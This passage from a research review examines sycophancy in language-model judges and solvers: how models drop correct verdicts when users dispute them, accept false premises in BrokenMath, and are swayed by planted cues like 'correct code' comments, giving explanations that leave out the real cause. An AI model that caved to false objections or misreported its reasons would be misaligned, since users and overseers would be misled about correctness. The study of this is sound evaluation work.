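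The closest test with worked mathematics is much older. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (Wang, Yue and Sun, 2023) gave ChatGPT problems it had already solved correctly. A second copy of ChatGPT played a user who believed a wrong solution. Both stated their solutions, then each replied twice. The model failed if it ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Each discussion took place twice, once with the model's solution first and once with the user's, and a failure in either counted.

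The researchers asked ChatGPT in separate prompts to judge the user's wrong solutions. The table shows how often it rejected them and how often it later failed in discussion. The last column follows from the other figures and the overall failure rates.

| Task | Wrong solutions rejected | Failures if rejected | Failures if not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 64.0% | 37.4% | 49% |
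| PrOntoQA (logic) | 79.8% | 78.4% | 82% |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 90.2% | 19.1% | 57% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (commonsense) | 73.1% | 33.2% | 83% |
| Creak (commonsense) | 83.0% | 22.0% | 69% |

On mathematics, ChatGPT accepted a wrong answer in more than a third of the cases where it had previously rejected the user's solution. Wang and colleagues emphasise how little the failure rate drops when they count only rejected solutions. The comparison in the last two columns is more favourable to the model, especially on commonsense questions, where it was far less likely to be misled about solutions it had already rejected.

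Unlike in the four-step experiment, the model gave its verdict in a separate conversation, so it never had to withdraw it openly. The discussion also included the model's own correct solution. A failure in either of two discussions counted, so the rates are higher than they would be for a single exchange. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, which is far behind current models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

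### When users dispute a model's own answer

Many more studies challenge an answer that the model produced itself, as Wang and colleagues do in their full results. In one problem, four friends equally share seven pizzas with eight slices each. ChatGPT correctly calculated that each friend gets 14 slices (7 × 8 = 56 and 56 ÷ 4 = 14). The simulated user replied that the pizzas had 14 slices in total, so each person could have 4. ChatGPT apologised and agreed.

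Of the 464 GSM8K problems that ChatGPT had solved, it failed on 36.0% when it presented its solution first, on 12.3% when the user did, and on 41.6% in at least one of the two discussions. GPT-4 did somewhat better on 200 problems, with corresponding failure rates of 29.0%, 7.0% and 32.0%. On logic problems, however, ChatGPT failed more often when the user went first. In half of 30 sampled GSM8K failures, the model gave in directly to the user's solution or criticism. In the others, it argued about minor points or misunderstood the user.

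Later tests used longer exchanges and paid more attention to whether a model's answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. SycEval (2025), for example, used escalating objections and compared the answers with a reference, so the two kinds of change can be told apart.

Huang and Zhang asked six models to track two numbers through repeated updates and say whether one of them would end above a threshold. When a user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers at a rate 51 points higher than right ones. It often redid the calculation in its reply, and most of those replies reached the correct answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion raised the rate of changed answers by about 70 points, and the model abandoned right answers at a rate 16.5 points higher than wrong ones. A single flip rate would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from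 Haiku's harmful flips.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested recent models in conversations of up to 25 turns. Another model played a user with a mistaken belief, who never conceded and had to offer a new argument each time. In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and still held firmly to this at turn 9, but it agreed with the user at turn 12.

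The table shows how often each model endorsed the false belief, or did not start with the correct position, across 100 questions based on a factual error.

| Model | Did not start with the correct position | Failed by turn 5 | Failed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |

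The final two columns include the failures at the start, but those are only a small part of the totals. The same models were more resistant when the false belief was a stereotype about a group of people, with failure rates of 20% to 62% by turn 25.

Tang and colleagues emphasise that failures increase with the length of the conversation. GPT-5.6 Terra failed on 25 questions by turn 5 and another 40 after that, so a short test would have missed most of its failures. Only the size of the increase is informative, though. The measure can't show a decrease, because a conversation ends at the first failure and the model has no chance to recover. Claude Sonnet 5 decided which replies counted as failures, including its own. A human reviewer agreed with 88 of 100 of its decisions, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

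### How far those results apply to verdicts

A model defending a verdict is in a similar position to one defending its own answer. In both cases, the user disputes something the model has already said, and the model can check the evidence, defer to the user or keep its first reply. SPINE resembles judging more closely than most studies of a model's own answers do, because the user begins with a false belief that the model has to reject.

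*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accepted the same counterargument more often when a user made it in reply to their answer than when the answer and counterargument were presented side by side for comparison. This suggests that a judge could recognise a bad objection when comparing two arguments but still accept it when a user makes it directly.

However, the rates for solving problems are unlikely to carry over to verdicts. A verdict usually has two options, so telling a model that its verdict is wrong implies the other one, whereas an open-ended maths problem has many possible answers and the user may have to supply one. A judge can also reread the disputed solution and point to the faulty step without solving the whole problem itself.

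The same model can react differently to misleading feedback on different tasks. Huang and Zhang tested models on arithmetic and on short descriptions of behaviour, which the models had to judge wrong or acceptable. They focused on items where a model's answers already varied without any pressure. For GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, an opposing opinion had an effect more than 60 points larger on these moral questions than on comparable arithmetic ones. Haiku, by contrast, readily changed its answers on almost all the arithmetic. A model that keeps its answers to factual questions could therefore still change its verdicts on proofs, or the reverse.

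These experiments show that false objections can overturn right judgements on many tasks, including mathematics. But none of them applies all the controls to a recent model's verdicts on worked solutions, so they don't give a reliable harmful flip rate for a current judge of mathematical solutions. Anyone who needs that rate would have to measure it with the solutions and messages the judge is likely to encounter.

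### Denial, authority, argument and repetition

The wording of an objection can strongly affect whether a judge changes its verdict. *Jagged Judges* used the same texts for every type of message, so the types can be compared directly. The table shows the average share of verdicts that changed when judges had to choose between two options.

| Message | Changed after one message | Changed after ten messages |
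|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Claimed expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| Claimed agreement among three reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% |
| A mixture of these messages | 21.7% | 37.1% |
| Messages adapted to the judge's replies | 30.5% | 54.5% |

A claim that several reviewers disagreed was the most effective opening message. Citing a single expert was much less effective, and only slightly more effective than giving an argument. This result concerns contested judgements about texts, where other reviewers' opinions might be useful evidence. The validity of a proof step doesn't depend on how many people accept it, although a judge that is unsure of its own checking might still have some reason to consider their opinions.

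Repeating the same argument or claim of authority added less than five points over ten messages. Repeating mild doubt added more, mostly within the first two messages. Messages adapted to the judge's replies continued to overturn verdicts throughout the conversation. Tang and colleagues found a similar difference with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had failed on 20% of questions by turn 5 with fixed messages and on 50% with adapted ones. New arguments therefore pose more danger in a long dispute than repeated objections do.

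Judges were at first less likely to change a grade than a verdict. On a scale from 1 to 5, one expression of mild doubt changed the grade significantly in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 14.0% for verdicts with two options. Part of this difference comes from the definition, since a grade generally had to move by at least two points to count as significant. After ten claims that other reviewers disagreed, 39.6% of grades had changed significantly, almost as many as the 43.5% of verdicts.

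In SPINE, models weakened their position on 44% of the turns in which the user made an emotional appeal, compared with 26% for appeals to credibility, 22% for plain disagreement and 20% for faulty logic. These figures don't prove that emotion caused the difference, because the simulated user chose its approach in response to the conversation and may have turned to emotional appeals when a model was already close to giving in. A fairer test would assign the type of message at random.

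Politeness and confidence are poor predictors of how persuasive a message is. Huang and Zhang found that insults moved models less than civil objections did, and that more confident wording did not steadily make objections more persuasive. *Challenging the Evaluator* found that casually phrased feedback was more persuasive than formal criticism. A test that uses only formal objections could therefore underestimate how often a judge changes a right verdict in ordinary conversation.

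Different models are also vulnerable to different messages. Huang and Zhang compared a fairly confident opposing opinion with a hedged challenge that did not state the opposite verdict. The table shows how much each message increased the share of changed verdicts on the moral questions, after subtracting the changes that occurred without it.

| Model | Opposing opinion | Hedged challenge |
|---|---|---|
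| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Across ten models, the ranking under opposing opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking under challenges (an average correlation of −0.01). A developer choosing the firmest of these four judges would pick Sonnet 4.6 after testing only opposing opinions, but Sonnet 5 after testing only hedged challenges. The two rankings were more alike when models had to answer yes or no, so the answer format can also affect which judge seems best.

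The evidence is mixed on whether a detailed justification helps a judge keep its verdict. Huang and Zhang replaced some of the models' replies with prepared ones that contained either a bare moral verdict or a verdict with reasons. Across nine models, the reasons reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3.1 points on average. On arithmetic, a full calculation helped more. Sonnet 4.6 gave up right answers 4 to 6 points more often than in the control when its earlier reply contained a correct calculation, and 17 to 32 points more often when the reply contained just the final value and conclusion.

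The calculation could also make the model keep a wrong answer. When the researchers introduced an error into one round, Sonnet 4.6 became more likely to defend the resulting wrong answer when challenged, though it still corrected that answer far more often than it abandoned the right one. It is uncertain whether correct calculations protected right answers on a new set of problems, so it is too early to assume that a judge with detailed working will be hard to mislead.

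### Which verdicts change most easily

Misleading feedback most easily changes verdicts that already vary without it. Huang and Zhang sampled each model's answer to every moral question 21 times. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when at least four of the answers disagreed with the majority than when all 21 agreed.

Even on questions to which Claude Sonnet 5 had always given the same answer, the opinion increased the share of changed verdicts by 17.5 percentage points. Most questions were of this kind, so they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions swayed most. The opinion did not sway Claude Opus 5, even on questions where its own answers varied.

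When the nine judges in *Jagged Judges* disagreed about a text before any pressure, their verdicts on it were more likely to change later. The size of the majority predicted the rate of change better than whether one model repeated its verdict, with average correlations of 0.59 and 0.42 respectively. A developer could use such disagreement to decide which verdicts a person should check, but this would miss mistakes that the models share.

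A similar check would have missed many of ChatGPT's failures on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues sampled nine further solutions to each problem and looked at the problems where all nine were correct. The simulated user still misled ChatGPT on 35.1% of these, compared with 41.6% of all the problems it had initially solved.

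## Why models give way to false objections

A model may withdraw a correct verdict because that verdict was little more than a guess. It may instead have treated the objection as evidence and reasonably revised the verdict. Or it may have deferred to the user even though its own check still supported the verdict.

In the soda problem, the judge objected to the stray 3 but changed its verdict when the user cited the published answer. If it had never understood why the 3 was wrong, its first verdict was correct by luck. If it understood the mistake but reasoned that published answers are nearly always right, it was weighing evidence. If it was still sure of the mistake and agreed anyway, it was deferring to the user. The final reply could be the same in all three cases, so researchers have to vary the test conditions to tell them apart.

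| Test | Judge could not tell | Judge weighed evidence | Judge deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask it to check again, with no hint | Verdict often changes | Verdict rarely changes | Verdict rarely changes |
| Make the objector more reliable | Little effect | More verdicts change | Little effect |
| Show it the same argument outside a dispute | As many errors | As many errors | Fewer errors |
| Compare true and false objections | Equally successful | True ones succeed more | Both succeed often |

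The explanations can also combine, since a model that is unsure of its verdict has good reason to give an objection more weight. Inability to judge correctness fits Huang and Zhang's finding that objections had the most effect on answers that already varied, but it can hardly explain why ChatGPT gave up many answers that it had consistently reproduced.

### How much an objection should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far an objection should move a judge. It is easiest to use with odds. A judge that is 90% sure a solution is wrong starts with odds of 9 to 1, and an objection changes them as follows:

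new odds that it is wrong = old odds × P(objection if wrong) / P(objection if correct)

Suppose the user claims that the solution is correct, and users like this one are right 70% of the time. They would make the claim about 30% of wrong solutions and 70% of correct ones. The odds that the solution is wrong would then fall from 9 to 1 to about 3.9 to 1 (9 × 0.3 / 0.7). The judge's confidence that the solution is wrong should therefore drop from 90% to about 79%, which is not enough to change its verdict.

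If the user is right 90% of the time, the odds that the verdict is correct fall to 1 to 1. In general, one unsupported objection should overturn a verdict only if the user's accuracy is higher than the judge's confidence in that verdict. This assumes that the user and the judge make mistakes independently.

Several objections can justify reversing a verdict when one would not. If a judge starts out 90% sure that a solution is wrong, the odds are 9 to 1. If three people who are each right 70% of the time then independently say the solution is correct, the odds fall to 9 × (0.3 / 0.7)³, or about 0.7 to 1, and the judge should be only 41% sure that it is wrong. The most effective opening message in *Jagged Judges* claimed that three reviewers disagreed with the judge. Giving way to that message may therefore have been partly reasonable, although the judges had no proof that the reviewers existed.

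When one person repeats the same objection, the repetitions add no new evidence. A student who defends every solution, right or wrong, also provides no evidence, because the two probabilities in the formula are equal and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

When an objection contains an argument, however, the judge can check it. If the argument exposes a real mistake in the judge's reasoning, the judge should change its verdict, no matter how unreliable the user is. If the judge finds the argument invalid, only the user's opinion is left, and it should get no more than the weight given by the formula.

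### The same argument in and out of a dispute

*Challenging the Evaluator* tests for deference by presenting the same argument to a model in different ways. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. For each model, the researchers collected questions that another model had answered differently. The tested model was right on about half of these, and the other model was right on the rest.

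In one version of the test, the model saw the question and both answers together and chose the more accurate one. In the other, the model gave its own answer first, and a user then replied with the other model's full reasoning. The table shows how often each model adopted the other answer when its own was right and when its own was wrong.

| Model | Right answers given up, side by side | Right answers given up, rebuttal | Wrong answers corrected, side by side | Wrong answers corrected, rebuttal |
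|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 23.5% | 39.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16.3% | 20.8% | 39.7% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.1% | 66.5% | 73.6% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.7% | 26.8% | 54.5% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.3% | 27.5% | 41.1% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 80.3% | 69.7% | 91.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.7% | 49.6% | 55.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.5% | 66.7% | 71.3% | 89.1% |
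| Average | 31.1% | 45.2% | 55.7% | 66.4% |

When the models saw their correct answers side by side with wrong ones, they gave up 31% of them. Nobody was pressing them, so these errors reflect limited ability on questions hard enough for two models to disagree. When the same reasoning was presented as a user's rebuttal, they gave up 45%. Seven of the eight models gave way more often in the dispute, with the largest increases among the three Llama models, while GPT-4o mini gave way less often.

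The models also corrected more of their wrong answers in the dispute. The difference between the two rates, which shows how well a model separates good rebuttals from bad ones, fell only from 24.6 to 21.1 points. The dispute therefore did little to weaken the models' ability to recognise the better argument, and mainly made them more willing to accept whatever the user sent. Deference to the user would produce this result, but a preference for the most recent text could too.

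In this experiment, half of the disputed answers are right, and switching to the other answer raises accuracy by about 12 points in the side-by-side comparison and 11 points in the dispute. If 90% of the disputed answers were right and the switching rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same, accuracy would fall by 22 points in the side-by-side comparison and 34 points in the dispute.

The rebuttal in this comparison was only a mild request to assess some reasoning and choose a final answer. Blunter wording had a much larger effect. The models abandoned 16% of their correct answers when a message in the same neutral format gave the letter of the other answer without any reasoning, and 76% when the user wrote "The answer should be C".

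Both messages give a letter but no reason for choosing it. A model could take the blunt message as a sign that the user has the answer key, but deference probably accounts for much of the 60-point difference.

The content of an objection also mattered. In the neutral format, models gave up 34% of their right answers when they saw about half of the opposing reasoning and 45% when they saw all of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored the reasoning on both sides of 319 disputes on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher than the original when models gave way and 2.6 points lower when they held firm. The models were therefore weighing the arguments to some extent, as well as deferring.

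### Advice of stated reliability

Researchers can compare a model's response to an objection directly with Bayes' rule only if the model knows how reliable the objector is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two figures was the latitude of a city. They then told the models what another model had answered and how often that model was right, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could choose whether its answer agreed with the first.

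In the conversation, the researchers either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Most of the tests used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The researchers measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to each option, adjusted to match how often it was right.

When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence by an average of 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice changed it by only 1.1 times as much. The table compares the confidence below which Gemma switched answers more than half the time with the level at which an ideal judge would switch.

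| Stated accuracy of the opposing advice | Ideal judge switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On a two-option question, advice that is right half the time carries no information, yet Gemma usually followed it when its confidence in its own answer was below 77%. Gemma did respond to the advice's stated accuracy and kept its most confident answers, so it was using the evidence, but it gave uninformative advice too much weight.

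Opposing advice changed 39% of Gemma's answers when its first answer was visible and 85% when that answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, because showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence even when the second message contained no advice. The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model.

After allowing for this bias, the researchers found that opposing advice still had about twice the proper effect on visible answers. But the two errors had opposite effects, and on average Gemma ended up about 9 points too confident in its first answer. The study therefore doesn't show that a model always gives way too easily when it can see its answer, but it suggests that a judge would be easier to mislead if its verdict were deleted from the conversation and the objection left in.

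GPT-4o showed the same biases. A statistical model that the researchers fitted to Gemma's answers to factual questions about geography also predicted its behaviour on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, so the pattern extends beyond geography.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain these results, because a sycophantic model should overweight agreement as well as disagreement. That depends on how sycophancy is defined, since a model that had learned in training to accept corrections might overweight only disagreement. In addition, the advice came from another model, so the experiment can't measure how far models defer to users.

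### Bare denials and the effect of preference training

A denial with no argument gives a model nothing to check. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, tested such denials on Resonance-8B, a small model that predicts the main product of a chemical reaction. They built it from Qwen3-8B in three stages:

1. The model learned from explanations written by a stronger model, Kimi K3.
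2. It learned from its own correct predictions.
3. It learned from pairs of its own predictions, one correct and one incorrect. This is preference training, which makes a model favour the better output in each pair.

After each prediction on 5,000 test reactions, the researchers either asked the model to review its answer or told it the answer was incorrect, whether or not it was. For comparison, they also had the model attempt the same reactions again without seeing its first answer.

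| Second attempt | Right answers lost, stage 1 | Right answers lost, stage 2 | Right answers lost, stage 3 | Wrong answers corrected, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 1.1–1.8% |
| Denial | 31.0% | 21.5% | 32.3% | 6.0–6.4% |
| Fresh attempt | 41.8% | 28.0% | 25.1% | 17.2–17.7% |

Telling the model that its answer was wrong made it abandon 22–32% of its right answers and correct only about 6% of its wrong ones. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that the model treats negative feedback as an instruction to change its answer, which they call a form of sycophancy. Citing an authority did not make the model give way more often. It abandoned slightly fewer right answers (20–30%) when the message said that an evaluator had marked the answer wrong.

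The fresh attempts complicate this interpretation. After the first two stages, the model lost more right answers when it started again than after a denial, so many of its right answers were partly luck. The low losses after a neutral review may come from the same tendency to keep a visible answer that Gemma showed. The model was also right on only 29–42% of its first attempts, so accepting a denial was reasonable.

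Lack of ability is a weaker explanation for giving way after preference training. The model became more accurate and its fresh attempts more consistent, yet it gave up 32% of its right answers after a denial, up from 22% before this training. Starting again would now have kept more right answers and corrected more wrong ones than responding to the denial did. A denial lowered accuracy by 9.2 points compared with a neutral review, up from 4.1 points before.

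Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences may make models too deferential. That can't directly explain the change here, because the training pairs ranked correct chemistry above incorrect chemistry and contained no user opinions. Preference training may therefore make a model more sensitive to denials even when the training never rewards agreement. The evidence comes from one training run of one small model, and the researchers did not repeat the feedback tests on their 27-billion-parameter version.

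### A search for deference inside the model

If models deferred through a single internal mechanism, researchers might be able to detect and weaken it. Each layer of a model represents the conversation as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over the cases in which the model gives way, then subtract the average over the cases in which it holds firm, to get what is called a direction. If this direction predicts when the model will give way, engineers can try to remove it from the model's calculations while the model replies.

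Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for such a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models answered trivia questions, and a scripted user then disputed every answer. Qwen replaced 42% of its right answers with wrong ones and corrected only 12.5% of its wrong answers. For Llama, the figures were 43% and 14%.

The researchers scored each direction by how often it ranked a case of giving way above a case of holding firm, so random guessing would score 0.5. In an early test on 52 cases, the best direction in Qwen scored 0.81, but the score fell to 0.53 on questions that the researchers had left out when calculating the direction. With 1,536 numbers in each list and so few cases, this method can separate almost any two groups.

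With the full data, the best scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 minimum the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction. The same method detected perfectly whether a conversation contained an objection, so it can find a direction where one exists.

The failed search rules out little because it covered only one kind of pattern, at one point in the conversation, in two very small models. Aamir and Bin Adil cite other work in which researchers reduced sycophancy by adjusting a few attention heads, the components that pass information between words.

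Aamir and Bin Adil's comparison of objections bears more directly on the three explanations. Qwen gave way to 38% of objections from a self-described expert and to 50% of those that just asked whether it was sure, although an expert's opinion should count for more than an ordinary user's doubt. Llama gave way to about 37% and 38% of these objections, respectively. It gave way most often (52%) when the user was upset by the answer, which is little evidence that a trivia answer is wrong. They suggest that each model's training may have taught it to defer to different kinds of message.

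### False cues without a dispute

A false cue in the material a judge reads can mislead it before it gives any verdict. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added comments to programs that people had written for programming contests. The comments did not change how the programs ran. The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts on 200 correct and 200 incorrect Python programs.

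| Added comment | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% | 72.7% |
| Beginner author | 79.6% | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| False description of the task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 71.5% |

The comments changed GPT-4o's balanced accuracy by less than 3 points, but they greatly changed which errors it made. The words "correct code" made it accept more of both the correct and the incorrect programs, while a false description of the task made it reject more of both. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, a user's rebuttal similarly changed the models' readiness to accept an answer more than their ability to recognise a good one.

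GPT-4o gave more weight to the words "correct code" than to a comment attributing the program to an expert, although the words are weaker evidence because anyone can write them above a broken program. The same two words also raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance rate for wrong programs by about 12 percentage points. Moon and colleagues also found that replacing short variable names with long random ones could make judges more lenient, although such names provide no information about correctness.

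Labels on the source of a text have a similar influence. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two answers or stories, with 100 pairs of each. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. It also favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert over those labelled as coming from an unknown source.

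It could be reasonable to give such labels some weight, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. However, neither model ever mentioned a label when explaining its choice, and both cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. A judge's explanation for changing a verdict is therefore poor evidence of the real cause. The models in *Challenging the Evaluator* likewise seldom apologised when they accepted a rebuttal, and instead changed or dropped their original reasoning to fit it.

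The false cue can also be the problem itself. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) rewrites 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions as plausible requests to prove something false. In one original problem, the task is to find every function that satisfies a certain equation, and the only solution is the function that is always zero. In the altered version, the task is to prove that a nonzero solution exists.

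GPT-5, the best of ten models, tried to prove false statements 29% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time. To see whether the models did this because they couldn't solve the problems, Petrov and colleagues also tested them on the original versions. The table shows the share of false statements each model tried to prove, for problems that required a proof.

| Model | Could solve the original | Could not solve the original |
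|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.3% | 70.9% |

Inability to solve the problem clearly contributes, since GPT-5 accepted false statements more than twice as often when it could not solve the original problem. But it still accepted about a fifth of them when it could solve the original. A small model decided which original proofs were correct, so some problems in the first column may belong in the second. Trust in the question is another possible cause, because people who set competition problems almost never ask for a proof of something false.

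When the researchers edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself and the user only asked for a proof, the rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 points. This makes deference to the user a less likely explanation. So at least part of the problem is that models accept whatever premise is already in the conversation, whoever introduced it.

### Remedies

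Telling a model to check the problem before solving it was the most effective remedy for some models in BrokenMath. It lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34 points, to about 36%. Most of the improvement came from replies that solved the intended problem without pointing out the error, so a user could still believe the false statement.

Other remedies helped less. Asking two Qwen3 models to rate their confidence in 16 attempts, then choosing the attempt with the highest or lowest rating, usually made little difference. Having the models repeatedly check and revise their own proofs lowered the rate by 8 to 13 points. Training the smaller model on 13,000 examples, mostly of models correctly rejecting false statements, lowered it only from 55.6% to 51.0%. For code, Moon and colleagues asked judges to write test cases before judging, but misleading comments still influenced them.

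A user can also start a new session and present the disagreement as two answers to compare, as *Challenging the Evaluator* recommends. Of all the formats in that study, this one had the largest difference between wrong answers corrected and right answers given up. For a disputed verdict, the user could similarly show a fresh judge the solution with the arguments for and against it, without revealing which side they take. None of these experiments tested that on worked solutions.

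Neutral wording helps when a new session isn't practical. Resonance-8B gave up at most 6% of its right answers when asked to review them, but up to 32% when told they were wrong. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, models gave up 76% of their right answers when the other answer was asserted, but only 16% when it was presented neutrally.

Neutral wording also prevents many valid corrections. Models corrected 93% of their wrong answers when the user asserted the right one, but only 32% when the message presented it neutrally. If half of the models' disputed answers are right, both wordings improve accuracy by 8 or 9 points. If 90% are right, the neutral wording lowers accuracy by 12 points and the assertion lowers it by 59. When the neutral message included the full reasoning, models corrected 66% of their wrong answers but gave up 45% of their right ones.

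## What happens when verdicts drive revision or training

In many systems, the objection to a solution comes from a judge instead of a user, and the solver revises its work in response. The usual loop has four steps:

1. The solver writes a solution.
2. The judge gives a verdict, often with an explanation.
3. If the verdict is "incorrect", the solver reads the explanation and writes a new solution.
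4. The judge reads the new solution, and the process repeats until the judge accepts one or the loop reaches a set number of rounds.

### How revision can lower accuracy

When a model wrongly rejects a correct solution, the solution goes back for revision, which may introduce an error. The loop ends once the model accepts a solution, so a wrong solution that it accepts goes uncorrected.

Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 problems right, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 40%. The judge rejects 8 of the correct solutions and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. If revision breaks half of the rejected correct solutions and fixes a quarter of the rejected wrong ones, the solver loses 4 right answers and gains 2, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. The other 12 wrong solutions are never revised because the judge accepted them. The table shows the same round of revision with better judges.

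| TPR | TNR | Correct solutions spoiled | Wrong solutions repaired | Correct after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 4 | 2 | 78 |
| 90% | 100% | 4 | 5 | 81 |
| 100% | 40% | 0 | 2 | 82 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 5 | 85 |

If p is the share of correct solutions, b the share of rejected correct solutions that revision spoils, and r the share of rejected wrong solutions that it repairs, then

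change in accuracy = (1 − p) × TNR × r − p × (1 − TPR) × b

If the solver gets 30 of 100 problems right, the first judge in the table would raise accuracy to 35.5%, because there are more wrong solutions to fix and fewer correct ones to spoil. Revision loops are therefore most likely to do harm when the solver is already good.

The same judge would still be useful for filtering the stronger solver's answers, because a filter can discard the answers the judge rejects, while a revision loop has to replace them.

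### Early experiments

Several papers in 2023 reported that models could improve their answers by criticising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of these gains to the use of an answer key. In those experiments, revision stopped as soon as the answer matched the key, so the model never revised a right answer.

When an answer key determined whether GPT-4 kept its answer, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself, its accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 38.1% after one round without it. A key is especially helpful on such questions because a model that knows which options are wrong can find the answer by elimination.

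The harm varied between models. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to between 88% and 91% after one round, depending on which of three review prompts it received. The smallest drop is one question out of 200. Llama 2, a much weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds with the default prompt.

Huang and colleagues also point out that revision should be compared with other methods that use the same amount of computation. They had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to GSM8K problems, which took nine responses per problem and raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0%. A majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. On a constrained writing task, an earlier study's gain from revision came largely from instructions that appeared only in the feedback prompt. When Huang and colleagues put these instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8%,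 and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

A program can replace the model as judge when a task has exact rules. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared the two on four tasks, with 100 problems for each. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The second task was graph colouring, where GPT-4 had already proved a poor judge. In Blocksworld, the solver finds a series of moves that rearranges blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with obscure names for the objects and actions.

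In every loop, GPT-4 proposed solutions for up to 15 rounds, and either GPT-4 or an exact program judged them. As a control, the researchers also asked GPT-4 the original question up to 15 times, without feedback or a record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Program says only "wrong" | Program names first error | Fresh attempts, program as judge |
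|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

False rejections explain the worst results. In separate tests of its judging, GPT-4 rejected 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans and about the same share of correct colourings, so the loop discarded most right answers and then ran out of rounds. On Blocksworld, it rejected 81% of the wrong plans and 15% of the correct ones. Most of its first plans were wrong, so revision could fix more plans than it could spoil, and accuracy rose by 15 points.

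Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, and that most of the gain comes from having many attempts and a program that recognises a correct one. Three of the tasks support this, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, well above the 68% from fresh attempts. Extra attempts helped little without the program. Choosing the most common of 15 GPT-4 answers gave an accuracy within two points of a single attempt on every task.

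### Errors that survive every round

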